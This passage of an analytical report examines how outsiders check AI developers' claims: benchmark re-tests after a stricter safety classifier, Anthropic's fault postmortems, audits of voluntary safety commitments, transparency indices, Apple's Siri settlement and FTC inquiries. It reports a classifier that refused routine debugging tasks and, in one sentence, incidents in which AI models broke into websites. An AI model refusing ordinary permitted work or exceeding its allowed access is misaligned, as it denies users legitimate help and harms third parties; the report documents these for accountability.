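A stricter classifier in front of an unchanged model is a less sinister explanation than secret weakening, but a programmer with similar tasks would have been no better off. Anyone using the API without the fallback would have received no answer to those tasks at all.

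### Mercor's smaller drop

Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train and evaluate AI models, also tested Fable 5 before and after the suspension. Its APEX-SWE benchmark covers integration (building and connecting software systems) and observability (finding faults from the records that running software produces). Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that in June the model solved 65.5% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 45.3% for Opus 4.8. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the version that returned in July solved 54.8%.

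The table applies the BridgeBench arithmetic to both organisations' results. The last column is the share of additional tasks that the July classifier must have flagged if every flagged task scored zero.

| Test | June | July | Additional tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeBench debugging | 86.2 | 25.9 | 70% |
| BridgeBench refactoring | 73.6 | 38.4 | 48% |
| BridgeBench hallucination | 75.9 | 61.7 | 19% |
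| APEX-SWE observability | 69.7 | 50.3 | 28% |
| APEX-SWE integration | 61.3 | 59.3 | 3% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6 | 43.3 | 1% |

APEX-Agents, a test of professional-services work, provides the best outside evidence that the model itself was the same. Fable 5 solved 246 of 480 tasks in June and 243 in July. If Anthropic had replaced it with a generally weaker model, this score should have fallen too. The July version used about 6% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, which might reflect a change in settings or ordinary variation.

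Almost all of the drop in the APEX-SWE score was in observability, and Anthropic had warned that the new classifier would flag more routine debugging. Mercor also blames the classifier. Chance is a less convincing explanation. Mercor gave its June score a margin of error of 6.2 points either way, and if the July score was equally uncertain, the difference between them has a margin of nearly nine points. The overall drop of 10.7 points is only slightly larger than that, but the 19-point drop in observability would be hard to explain by chance.

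Mercor's score is compatible with working fallbacks, unlike the BridgeBench debugging score. Opus 4.8 was 26 points behind Fable 5 on observability in June, so it scored about 44%. If it answered the flagged tasks at that level, about three-quarters of all tasks must have fallen back, compared with 28% if flagged tasks scored zero. A share that high is plausible because debugging usually takes many requests, and one flag can be enough to bring in the weaker model.

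Fable 5 still led the APEX-SWE ranking in July, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Mercor's results support the complaint that Fable 5 had become worse at debugging, but they don't support a loss anywhere near the 60 points in BridgeBench. The loss for a programmer depended heavily on the kind of work and on whether the software switched to Opus 4.8 after a refusal.

BridgeMind had made a similar claim in April, that Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", or deliberately weakened. It said the model's accuracy on the hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% within about a week. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier run had six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, Calcraft put the change at 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one invented answer. The mistake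 in April's comparison doesn't invalidate the July results, but it is a reason to want the task lists before relying on them. The 14-point drop on the hallucination test in July could easily be chance if that test still had only about 30 tasks.

Re-tests can also support a developer's account. Anthropic said in September that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives in cybersecurity. A benchmark report from Ruby on Rails (2026), an open-source project for building websites, contains a small example. One task was worded like the report of a penetration test, in which security specialists look for weaknesses in a client's system. Fable 5 failed it in all three attempts, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem listed in the task.

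This is only one task, so it can't confirm Anthropic's figure of 60% fewer false positives, but an outsider did notice the kind of improvement Anthropic had described. The same benchmark cost about 50% less to run with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, a larger saving than the 25% Anthropic had estimated for typical workloads.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Researchers had a similar argument about ChatGPT in 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT's paid service. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these figures as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

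The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the tests had measured changed behaviour, not lost ability. Every number in the first test was prime. The March version usually answered "prime" and the June version usually answered "not prime", so the score fell sharply even though neither version was reliably working out the answer. In the programming test, the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. The test didn't remove the marks, so it counted correct programs as failures.

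Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime and still found a drop in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. Half of the numbers were now prime, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The objection explained much of the original result but didn't show that GPT-4 was still as useful.

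A developer can truthfully say it hasn't weakened a model even when customers get worse results, because a model's behaviour can change while its abilities stay the same. In 2023, formatting marks broke software that expected plain code, and in 2026, refusals broke automated debugging. Customers could fix the formatting problem by deleting a few characters, but they had no easy fix for a classifier's refusals.

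### Faults that users noticed first

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when its own mistakes gave customers worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026, when the faults affected products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but not the API.

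| Problem | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to mid-September 2025, longer on Amazon's platform | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| Fault in choosing the next word | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for two other models |
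| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Less thorough work in Claude Code |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetful, repetitive sessions |
| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April 2026 | A 3% drop in one evaluation |

In both 2025 and 2026, users reported problems before Anthropic had found the causes. The 2025 reports began in early August, but the company couldn't distinguish them from the usual level of complaints and didn't open an investigation until late that month. In 2026 it started looking into reports in early March, but at first it couldn't reproduce the problems through its own use and tests. Willison (2026) concluded that the spring complaints had been "grounded in real problems", though the models themselves were not to blame.

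Anthropic's tests missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the final score on a task can hide them. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. In 2026, two unrelated changes hid the deleted-reasoning bug from Anthropic's staff, who took more than a week to find the cause. The instruction to write briefly had passed several weeks of internal testing, and the 3% drop appeared only when the company ran a broader set of evaluations.

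Anthropic's accounts are unusually informative because the company had access to the faulty systems and published details that embarrassed it. But they are the company's own explanations, and they don't cover everything users reported. Okoth mentions an independent analysis of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions, which found that the model's reasoning depth had fallen by about 67% by late February 2026, before the earliest change in Anthropic's account, on 4 March. A feature that let Opus 4.6 set the length of its own reasoning may partly explain this earlier drop. Okoth lists that feature among the deliberate product changes behind the complaints.

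The confirmed faults don't support BridgeMind's April claim either. By 13 April, when Okoth reported on the claim, Anthropic had reversed the cut in reasoning effort and fixed the fault that deleted reasoning, and it had not yet added the instruction to write briefly. Claude Code should therefore have performed better in a test that day than in late March. Users were right that something was wrong that spring, but the most widely shared evidence was poor.

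Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. In March, it lowered the default reasoning effort to medium to shorten long waits and help users stay within their usage limits, though it knew from its own tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results. It announced the change in the product and let users switch back, but most kept the new default. The 2026 statement is accurate because the model was the same, but many people got less careful work as a result of a deliberate decision.

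*Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) describes a similar problem. It argues that a company can change the quality of a model it hosts through a setting that customers can't read, even when nothing is broken and no one has bad intentions. In this case, Anthropic disclosed the setting. If a company didn't disclose such a change, customers would have to infer it from the model's answers.

### How much a screenshot proves

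A genuine screenshot can show that an error happened, and some errors are so distinctive that one example is strong evidence of a fault. In August 2025, a few people who had asked Claude a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, which a model that was working properly would almost never produce. A piece of careless code is much weaker evidence, because every model sometimes writes careless code.

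A convincing screenshot of an error doesn't show how often the error occurs. The wrong-server fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others never saw the problem. Both groups could post honest accounts and reach opposite conclusions about the model.

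Counts of complaints have a similar weakness. Maier reports that Claude Code users filed 35 complaints about unwarranted refusals in April 2026, more than in any earlier month. The increase may reflect a real change, since Opus 4.7 came out that month and users said it refused too often. But 35 is a very small number for a widely used product, and it can't be converted into a refusal rate because it depends on how many people used Claude Code and how many of them reported refusals.

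User reports are most useful when other people can reproduce the problem. Anthropic said that users who posted specific, reproducible examples helped it find the 2026 faults. An engineer can start investigating from a screenshot that includes the full request, the date and the product used, even though it is weak evidence of what the average customer experiences.

### What standing evaluators measure

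Several organisations routinely test new models and publish rankings. Their scores are independent of the developer's own tests, but many apply to the model at one moment, often around launch. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on a wide range of tests, evaluated Fable 5 before its release. It found that about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index were answered by Opus 4.8 instead, and it included those answers in the score. That score dates from early June, so it doesn't reflect the classifier that Anthropic added in July.

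Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, reported separate results for tasks Fable 5 worked on alone and tasks in which its predecessor, Opus 4.8, took over as a fallback. The pass rate was 22.8% when Fable 5 worked alone, close to GPT-5.5's, and 17.6% when Opus 4.8 took over. Claude Code recorded these handovers in a log separate from the answers, so an evaluator who didn't check the log could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days.

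Rankings don't always include the test date. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) notes that the AA-3D leaderboard, which ranks models on building interactive 3D scenes, doesn't show when Fable 5.2 was evaluated. The leaderboard's margin of error for the score covers uncertainty in the test but not later changes to the service.

Some sources that appear separate also share the same measurements. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes results for a set of coding tasks called CursorBench. It takes these results from the public leaderboard of Cursor, the company that made the test, so agreement between the two is not additional evidence. If Cursor doesn't re-test a model, Epoch AI's chart can't show that the model has changed.

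A few services are designed to detect change. AI Stupid Level (2026) tests models through their public APIs and has tracked Fable 5.1 since 2 September. It runs a coding suite of seven tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each task, and tests reasoning and the use of software tools daily. It ranks two models equally when the difference between them is too small for the test to measure. On the morning of 2 December, its latest run was only hours old.

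Frequent testing makes it easier to tell when a change happened, which a single launch score can't show. But the suite has only seven tasks, all in coding, so it can miss a classifier change that affects only biology or security work. Repeating each task seven times reduces the effect of luck but doesn't broaden the kinds of work tested. The suite also tests the API, so its scores wouldn't reflect a fault confined to Claude Code, like those of spring 2026.

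Developers' status pages are also frequently updated, but they mainly record whether the service works. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a notice from 27 November, concerned a rise in failed requests, not a decline in the quality of the model's answers. The company deployed a fix within minutes of posting it. Anthropic has also used the site to report quality faults. *Model output quality* (2025) gives dates in September 2025 for the diagnosis and fixes of one such incident. Anthropic marked it as resolved on 17 September, although, according to the company's longer account of the faults, one fix was still reaching customers on Amazon's platform.

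## Audits of whether companies keep their commitments

Re-tests can detect a change in a model, but checking whether a company kept its promises also requires a record of them. Several research groups and campaigning organisations have compiled records of commitments that many companies share and scored each company against them. Most of this work is about safety and transparency.

### The White House commitments

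Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The team split the commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording, and scored each one yes or no. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers scored every company separately, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

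The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with four points (13%). Results varied just as widely by subject:

| Action | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
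| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect result on capabilities to market forces, since companies want customers to know what their models can do. Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average score on the commitment to reward outsiders who report problems was 34%.

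A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may protect its weights well but keep the details from potential thieves. The researchers accept this objection but reply that at least one company had published evidence for each of the security indicators, so others could probably disclose more without much risk.

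A point can also be weak evidence that a company kept a commitment. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies make no models that generate these and automatically got all four points, out of a total of 30. Apple makes such models and got none of the four, so its total would have doubled if it had made only text models. Meta also got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

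The exact ranking is less reliable than the overall pattern. The top four companies were one point apart, and the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of 480 judgements, or about seven per company. The study is good evidence that OpenAI disclosed far more than Apple, but weak evidence that OpenAI kept its promises better than Anthropic.

The audit also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies scored well for things they would have done anyway.

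### The Seoul commitments

The promises that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check because they had a deadline. Each company had until 10 February 2025 to publish a policy for evaluating severe risks. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F.

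Six companies had fulfilled every part of the commitment, yet none got more than a B-, because the Midas Project also judged the quality of the policies and found the risk thresholds vague even at the leading companies. The count is therefore a better guide than the grades to which companies kept the promise.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives a later count. By December 2025, 20 companies had signed and 12 had published policies, so at least eight signatories had still not published one ten months after the original deadline. This comparison is a little unfair to the four newer signatories, because the UK government was still adding companies to the list three days before the deadline, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

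The Midas Project now tracks breaches of companies' safety policies and changes to their wording on a dashboard called Watchtower. Its cases include the Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1 disputes. Gallagher describes another from February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and classed it as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy appeared to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model. The company called the wording ambiguous and argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the matter before the release.

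In September 2026, the Midas Project found that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

Auditors need to track changes in wording because a company can avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. An auditor who compared the company's conduct only with its current policy would find no breach. Strict promises create a different problem for auditors. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities, since admitting to them could have forced a damaging slowdown. Karnofsky didn't think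 Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But if a company gave in to such pressure, an outside auditor would probably record that it had kept its promise.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices, including some they never promised. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded in full. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using an absolute standard and deciding how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas.

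The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025). An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth zero.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
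| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score changed by only 0.03 points, and one passage of the 2026 edition still gives the company a C+. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek each fell by more than half a point, which is stronger evidence of a decline. The Future of Life Institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. In early December 2026, the institute's website still listed the summer edition as the current one.

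The finding most relevant to promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their commitments to pause if their models approached a defined level of danger. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI can adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Reviewers said Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments made in earlier versions of its policy.

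The companies' main defence is that a pause by one developer achieves little if the others carry on. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". This may be a good reason to change the policy, but competitors were also racing ahead when the companies made the original promises. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a slowdown, provided that companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. A company is very unlikely to break such a promise, because the condition may never be met.

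Anthropic still got the highest grade for its safety policy, a B-, even though one reviewer thought its retreat had undermined such policies across the industry. The panel graded the quality of the whole policy, and Anthropic's was the most detailed. A company that weakens a strong policy can therefore outrank one that never had a policy. The grades don't cover Fable 5's safeguards, because the institute stopped collecting evidence six days before Anthropic launched the model.

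### Release reports and transparency scores

Two other large studies examine what developers disclose. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 183 sources from after release, 152 of them entirely from outsiders. It scored how well each covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour behind data and content moderation.

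Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. Part of that difference probably comes from how the researchers found outside papers. They searched for evaluations of these subjects, so every paper covered at least one, whereas a release report may have a different purpose. Outsiders also can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows facts such as where its training data came from or what it paid for moderation.

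In interviews, developers said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped people adopt the product or a regulation required them. The study does not test whether companies kept promises, since a missing figure breaks a promise only if the company had agreed to publish it. Its scores also exclude specialised safety tests, such as those for biological weapons.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of an annual project led by Stanford researchers, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to the effects of a model in use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. According to Stanford University (2025), IBM scored highest, and the companies fell into three groups, scoring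 around 75, 35 and 15.

The 18-point fall exaggerates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. If all four newcomers scored about 15, the other nine averaged about 51, so the newcomers could account for as much as 60% of the fall. Some companies still seem to have become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, which seems too large a drop to attribute to stricter indicators alone.

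### Whether anyone tracks delivery promises

None of these audits records when a company said a capability would arrive or a safeguard would loosen and then checks what happened. The AI Safety Index has no indicator for delivery dates. As of early December 2026, no other standing public tracker seems to do this, although several projects do part of it.

Evertune's *AI Model Release Tracker* listed 123 releases and updates from major developers by August 2026. It gives the date of each release and a note on what shipped, but not the date the company had promised. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks safeguards over time. It recorded how models from OpenAI and DeepSeek responded to more than 400 social issues, and detected policy changes that the companies had not announced. The same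 method could detect when a developer loosens a biology safeguard, but someone would have to write the biology questions and record what the developer had promised.

The blog Intelligibberish comes closest to scoring whether companies deliver what they promise, though only in occasional posts about technology executives' predictions. Its *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman told investors GPT-5 would arrive in summer 2025. OpenAI released it that August, but a faulty routing system sometimes gave users older models, so the blog rated the prediction "technically delivered". The blog's *AI Prediction Scorecard* notes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, predicted that Gemini 3 would be released by the end of 2025, and it shipped that November. Pichai made the prediction in October or November, when the model must have been nearly ready.

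Trade publications sometimes list late products. R&D World included xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 3.5 in one such list, and EMARKETER's *Amazon, Apple and Google made product promises they couldn’t keep in 2024* covered Amazon's delayed AI improvements to its Alexa assistant. These lists include only late products, so they can't show how often companies deliver on time.

### Why safety commitments get more scrutiny

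Auditors can assess vague promises if they define what counts as keeping them. In the White House commitments, companies agreed to "commit generally" to goals such as protecting children, and Wang and colleagues turned this into a yes-or-no indicator by deciding what evidence would be enough. An auditor could likewise decide that "soon" means within three months, so vague wording doesn't seem to explain why nobody tracks delivery promises.

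Safety commitments are also easier to audit in practice because companies often make them together. When 16 companies sign the same text, researchers can write one set of questions and compare the answers. Delivery promises are scattered across launch posts, interviews and social media, each with its own wording. An auditor would have to collect them as they appear and keep copies, because companies edit their pages afterwards, as Anthropic did with the Fable 5 system card.

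Developers also lose customers when they deliver new models late, because many customers are waiting for them, so there is less need for auditors to check those promises. Developers have less commercial reason to loosen safeguards on time, since the biologists and security researchers waiting for those changes are probably a small share of customers. Auditors put little pressure on developers to keep these promises either.

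Auditors may also not want to mark a company down for loosening a biology safeguard late, because that would give it a reason to loosen the safeguard too soon. The Future of Life Institute would probably see that incentive as harmful. Its chair, Max Tegmark, has described AI companies as "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

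### How auditors' aims can affect scores

Axios points out that the institute has long advocated strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share this concern. The choice of indicators reflects these aims. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and another is whether the company completed the institute's own survey. A company could do badly on both indicators without breaking any of its promises.

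These two indicators probably have little effect on most rankings. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators in that area equally, each would be worth at most 0.07 points of the overall score. That is enough to matter only in very close cases, such as that of Z.ai, which completed the survey and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

The reviewers' views probably affect how high the grades are more than how the companies rank. A panel less worried about losing control of AI might have given Anthropic a B+ and Mistral a D. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also took the top three places in the White House study, which used a very different method. But IBM came first on transparency despite scoring only 53% on the White House commitments, so a company's rank depends a good deal on which subject the auditors chose.

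Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises developers of open models, whose customers decide which safety controls to add. This is a reasonable objection to some indicators, such as the one on stopping customers from removing safeguards through further training. But it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety policy, since developers of open models can publish one as easily as other developers.

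An auditor's opinion of a company can also influence how the auditor describes a promise the company kept. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of OpenAI's first year under an agreement with California's attorney general, covers a requirement that OpenAI add a director who serves only on its nonprofit's board. The report acknowledges that OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, but says the company met the requirement "just barely" and that the timing looks like a public relations move. Those last two claims are interpretations, which readers can reject while still accepting the appointment date.

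Auditors whom the companies pay have the opposite incentive. The AI Safety Index lists payment by developers among the things that limit the independence of outside safety testing. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors could see evidence that campaigners and academics can't, such as how a company protects its model weights. But Gallagher warns that even an independent audit is worth little if the company wrote itself an undemanding standard. Because the agreement sets a firm date, outsiders will at least be able to check whether the companies hired the auditors on time.

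## What regulators, courts and company filings can establish

Outside auditors depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. Regulators and courts can order a company to hand over internal records, such as the traffic data behind a false-positive rate or staff emails about a release date. A company that sells shares to the public must also describe its business and risks, and investors can sue if the description is false. But breaking a promise is not always illegal, and much of what regulators collect stays confidential.

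### Apple's delayed Siri features

Apple showed a more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, in June 2024 and advertised it with the iPhone 16 that September. The new Siri would understand what was on the screen, draw on personal information and carry out tasks across several apps. In March 2025 Apple delayed these features and withdrew the advertisements, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026).

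In April 2025, the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own review body, found that Apple had put "Available Now" at the top of a web page, above descriptions of many AI features (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims*, 2025). Readers would reasonably have thought that all of these features came with the new phone, but Apple released several, including its image tools and a link to ChatGPT, in updates between October 2024 and March 2025.

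Apple first advertised some features under the heading "Available Now" before it had released them. It disclosed this in footnotes, but the reviewers found them neither clear enough nor close enough to the claim. Although Apple had released those features by the time of the decision, the reviewers still objected because the claim had been untrue when Apple first made it. They did not rule on the Siri features listed under the same heading, because Apple had already corrected that part and dropped its Siri video. Apple disagreed with the findings on the features it had released but agreed to follow the recommendations.

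The first lawsuit came in March 2025, days after Apple acknowledged the delay, according to Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025). The plaintiffs said Apple had promoted abilities that did not exist and had led buyers to expect them sooner than they came, according to The Washington Times (2026). Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the plaintiffs had not shown they relied on any false statement.

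Apple and the plaintiffs agreed on a $250 million settlement in May 2026. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Apple admits no wrongdoing, and people in the United States can claim if they bought certain iPhones between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) puts the alleged damages at about $2.26 billion on 37 million phones, or roughly $61 each, while the settlement comes to less than $7 each. The Next Web reports payments of $25 to $95 per phone, but $250 million would cover $25 on 10 million phones before legal fees, so the parties evidently expected most owners not to claim.

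The settlement still needs a judge's final approval. The lawyers asked for preliminary approval on 5 May, according to Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *$250 Million Settlement Proposed in Apple AI False Advertising Case*. Under the agreement's default timetable, the final hearing takes place at least 195 days after the judge grants preliminary approval, so no earlier than 16 November. The time for appeals must also run out before the settlement takes effect, which could not have happened by early December unless the court shortened the timetable.

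Because the parties settled, the case doesn't establish that Apple's advertisements were illegal. Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped iPhone AI* reports that the plaintiffs listed the timing of the features' release among the risks of going to trial. Apple could have argued that buyers who got the features late had lost little. In the agreement, Apple says it "anticipates" delivering more Siri features in future updates, but this time gives no date.

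### When a release claim is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US agency for consumer protection. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about the product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. State laws use similar ideas and often let customers sue, which the FTC Act does not.

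Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, is not grounds for a lawsuit, because reasonable buyers don't rely on it. Courts look at whether a claim is specific and measurable. "The world's most helpful assistant" is puffery, while "answers 95% of medical questions" is specific enough to disprove.

If a company promised to "reduce false positives as quickly as we can", the promise would be very hard to challenge because it has no date or target. But a promise also implies that the company intends to keep it. If internal emails showed that managers had already decided not to work on false positives, the promise would have been misleading when the company published it. A customer would need those emails to prove this, and would also have to show that the promise mattered to people's decisions to buy.

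Another invented sentence, "fewer than 5% of sessions are affected", is much riskier for the company, because its own records can prove it false, for example by showing a rate of 8%. If nobody measured the rate before publication, the company had no reasonable basis for the claim, even if the figure later proves correct. If a stricter classifier later pushes the rate above 5%, the company also has to remove the sentence from its marketing.

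An accurate average can still mislead people whose experience is far from average. Suppose safeguards interrupt 40,000 of a million sessions, or 4%. Suppose also that biologists account for 20,000 of the million sessions and that safeguards interrupt 16,000 of theirs, or 80%. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, so the 5% claim would probably be acceptable in a general announcement but deceptive in an advertisement to biology laboratories.

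The Apple review is also relevant to how developers present benchmark results. A reviewer could object that Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's biology fallbacks too far from the scientific results in the same announcement. Anthropic could reply that the disclosure was in the main text rather than a footnote, and that organisations choosing an AI model read more carefully than people buying a phone.

### The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

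The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, and Walker (2026) reported on the inquiry on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later, the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. A spokesperson confirmed the demands and said the subject was possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

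The details of the FTC's demands are less certain because they come from an unnamed source. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguarding practices, privacy policies and marketing materials. With both marketing and safeguarding documents, the FTC could compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. It could find out, for instance, how Anthropic calculated its figure of less than 5% of sessions. But the inquiry followed incidents in which AI models broke into websites, and the FTC has not said it is looking at promises to loosen safeguards.

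On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, writes that this appears to confirm Anthropic's warning to investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. But the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI and said it had demanded testimony from people at other AI companies, so the evidence that Anthropic was treated disproportionately is mixed. The FTC is linked to the administration's wider AI policy through its chair, Andrew Ferguson, who also co-chairs President Trump's task force on superintelligence.

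The FTC can demand documents from a company without accusing it of anything. It can also close an inquiry without publishing what it found. If it sues or settles, it normally publishes a complaint identifying the statements it considers deceptive. So far, the public knows that the inquiry exists and roughly what it covers, but has not seen the evidence.

Court cases are usually more open. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. If that case goes to trial, internal documents about OpenAI's safety claims could become public.

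### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act both require developers of the most powerful models to document how they manage severe risks. A voluntary EU code of practice explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The table lists, in simplified form, the duties that matter most for release claims.

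| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
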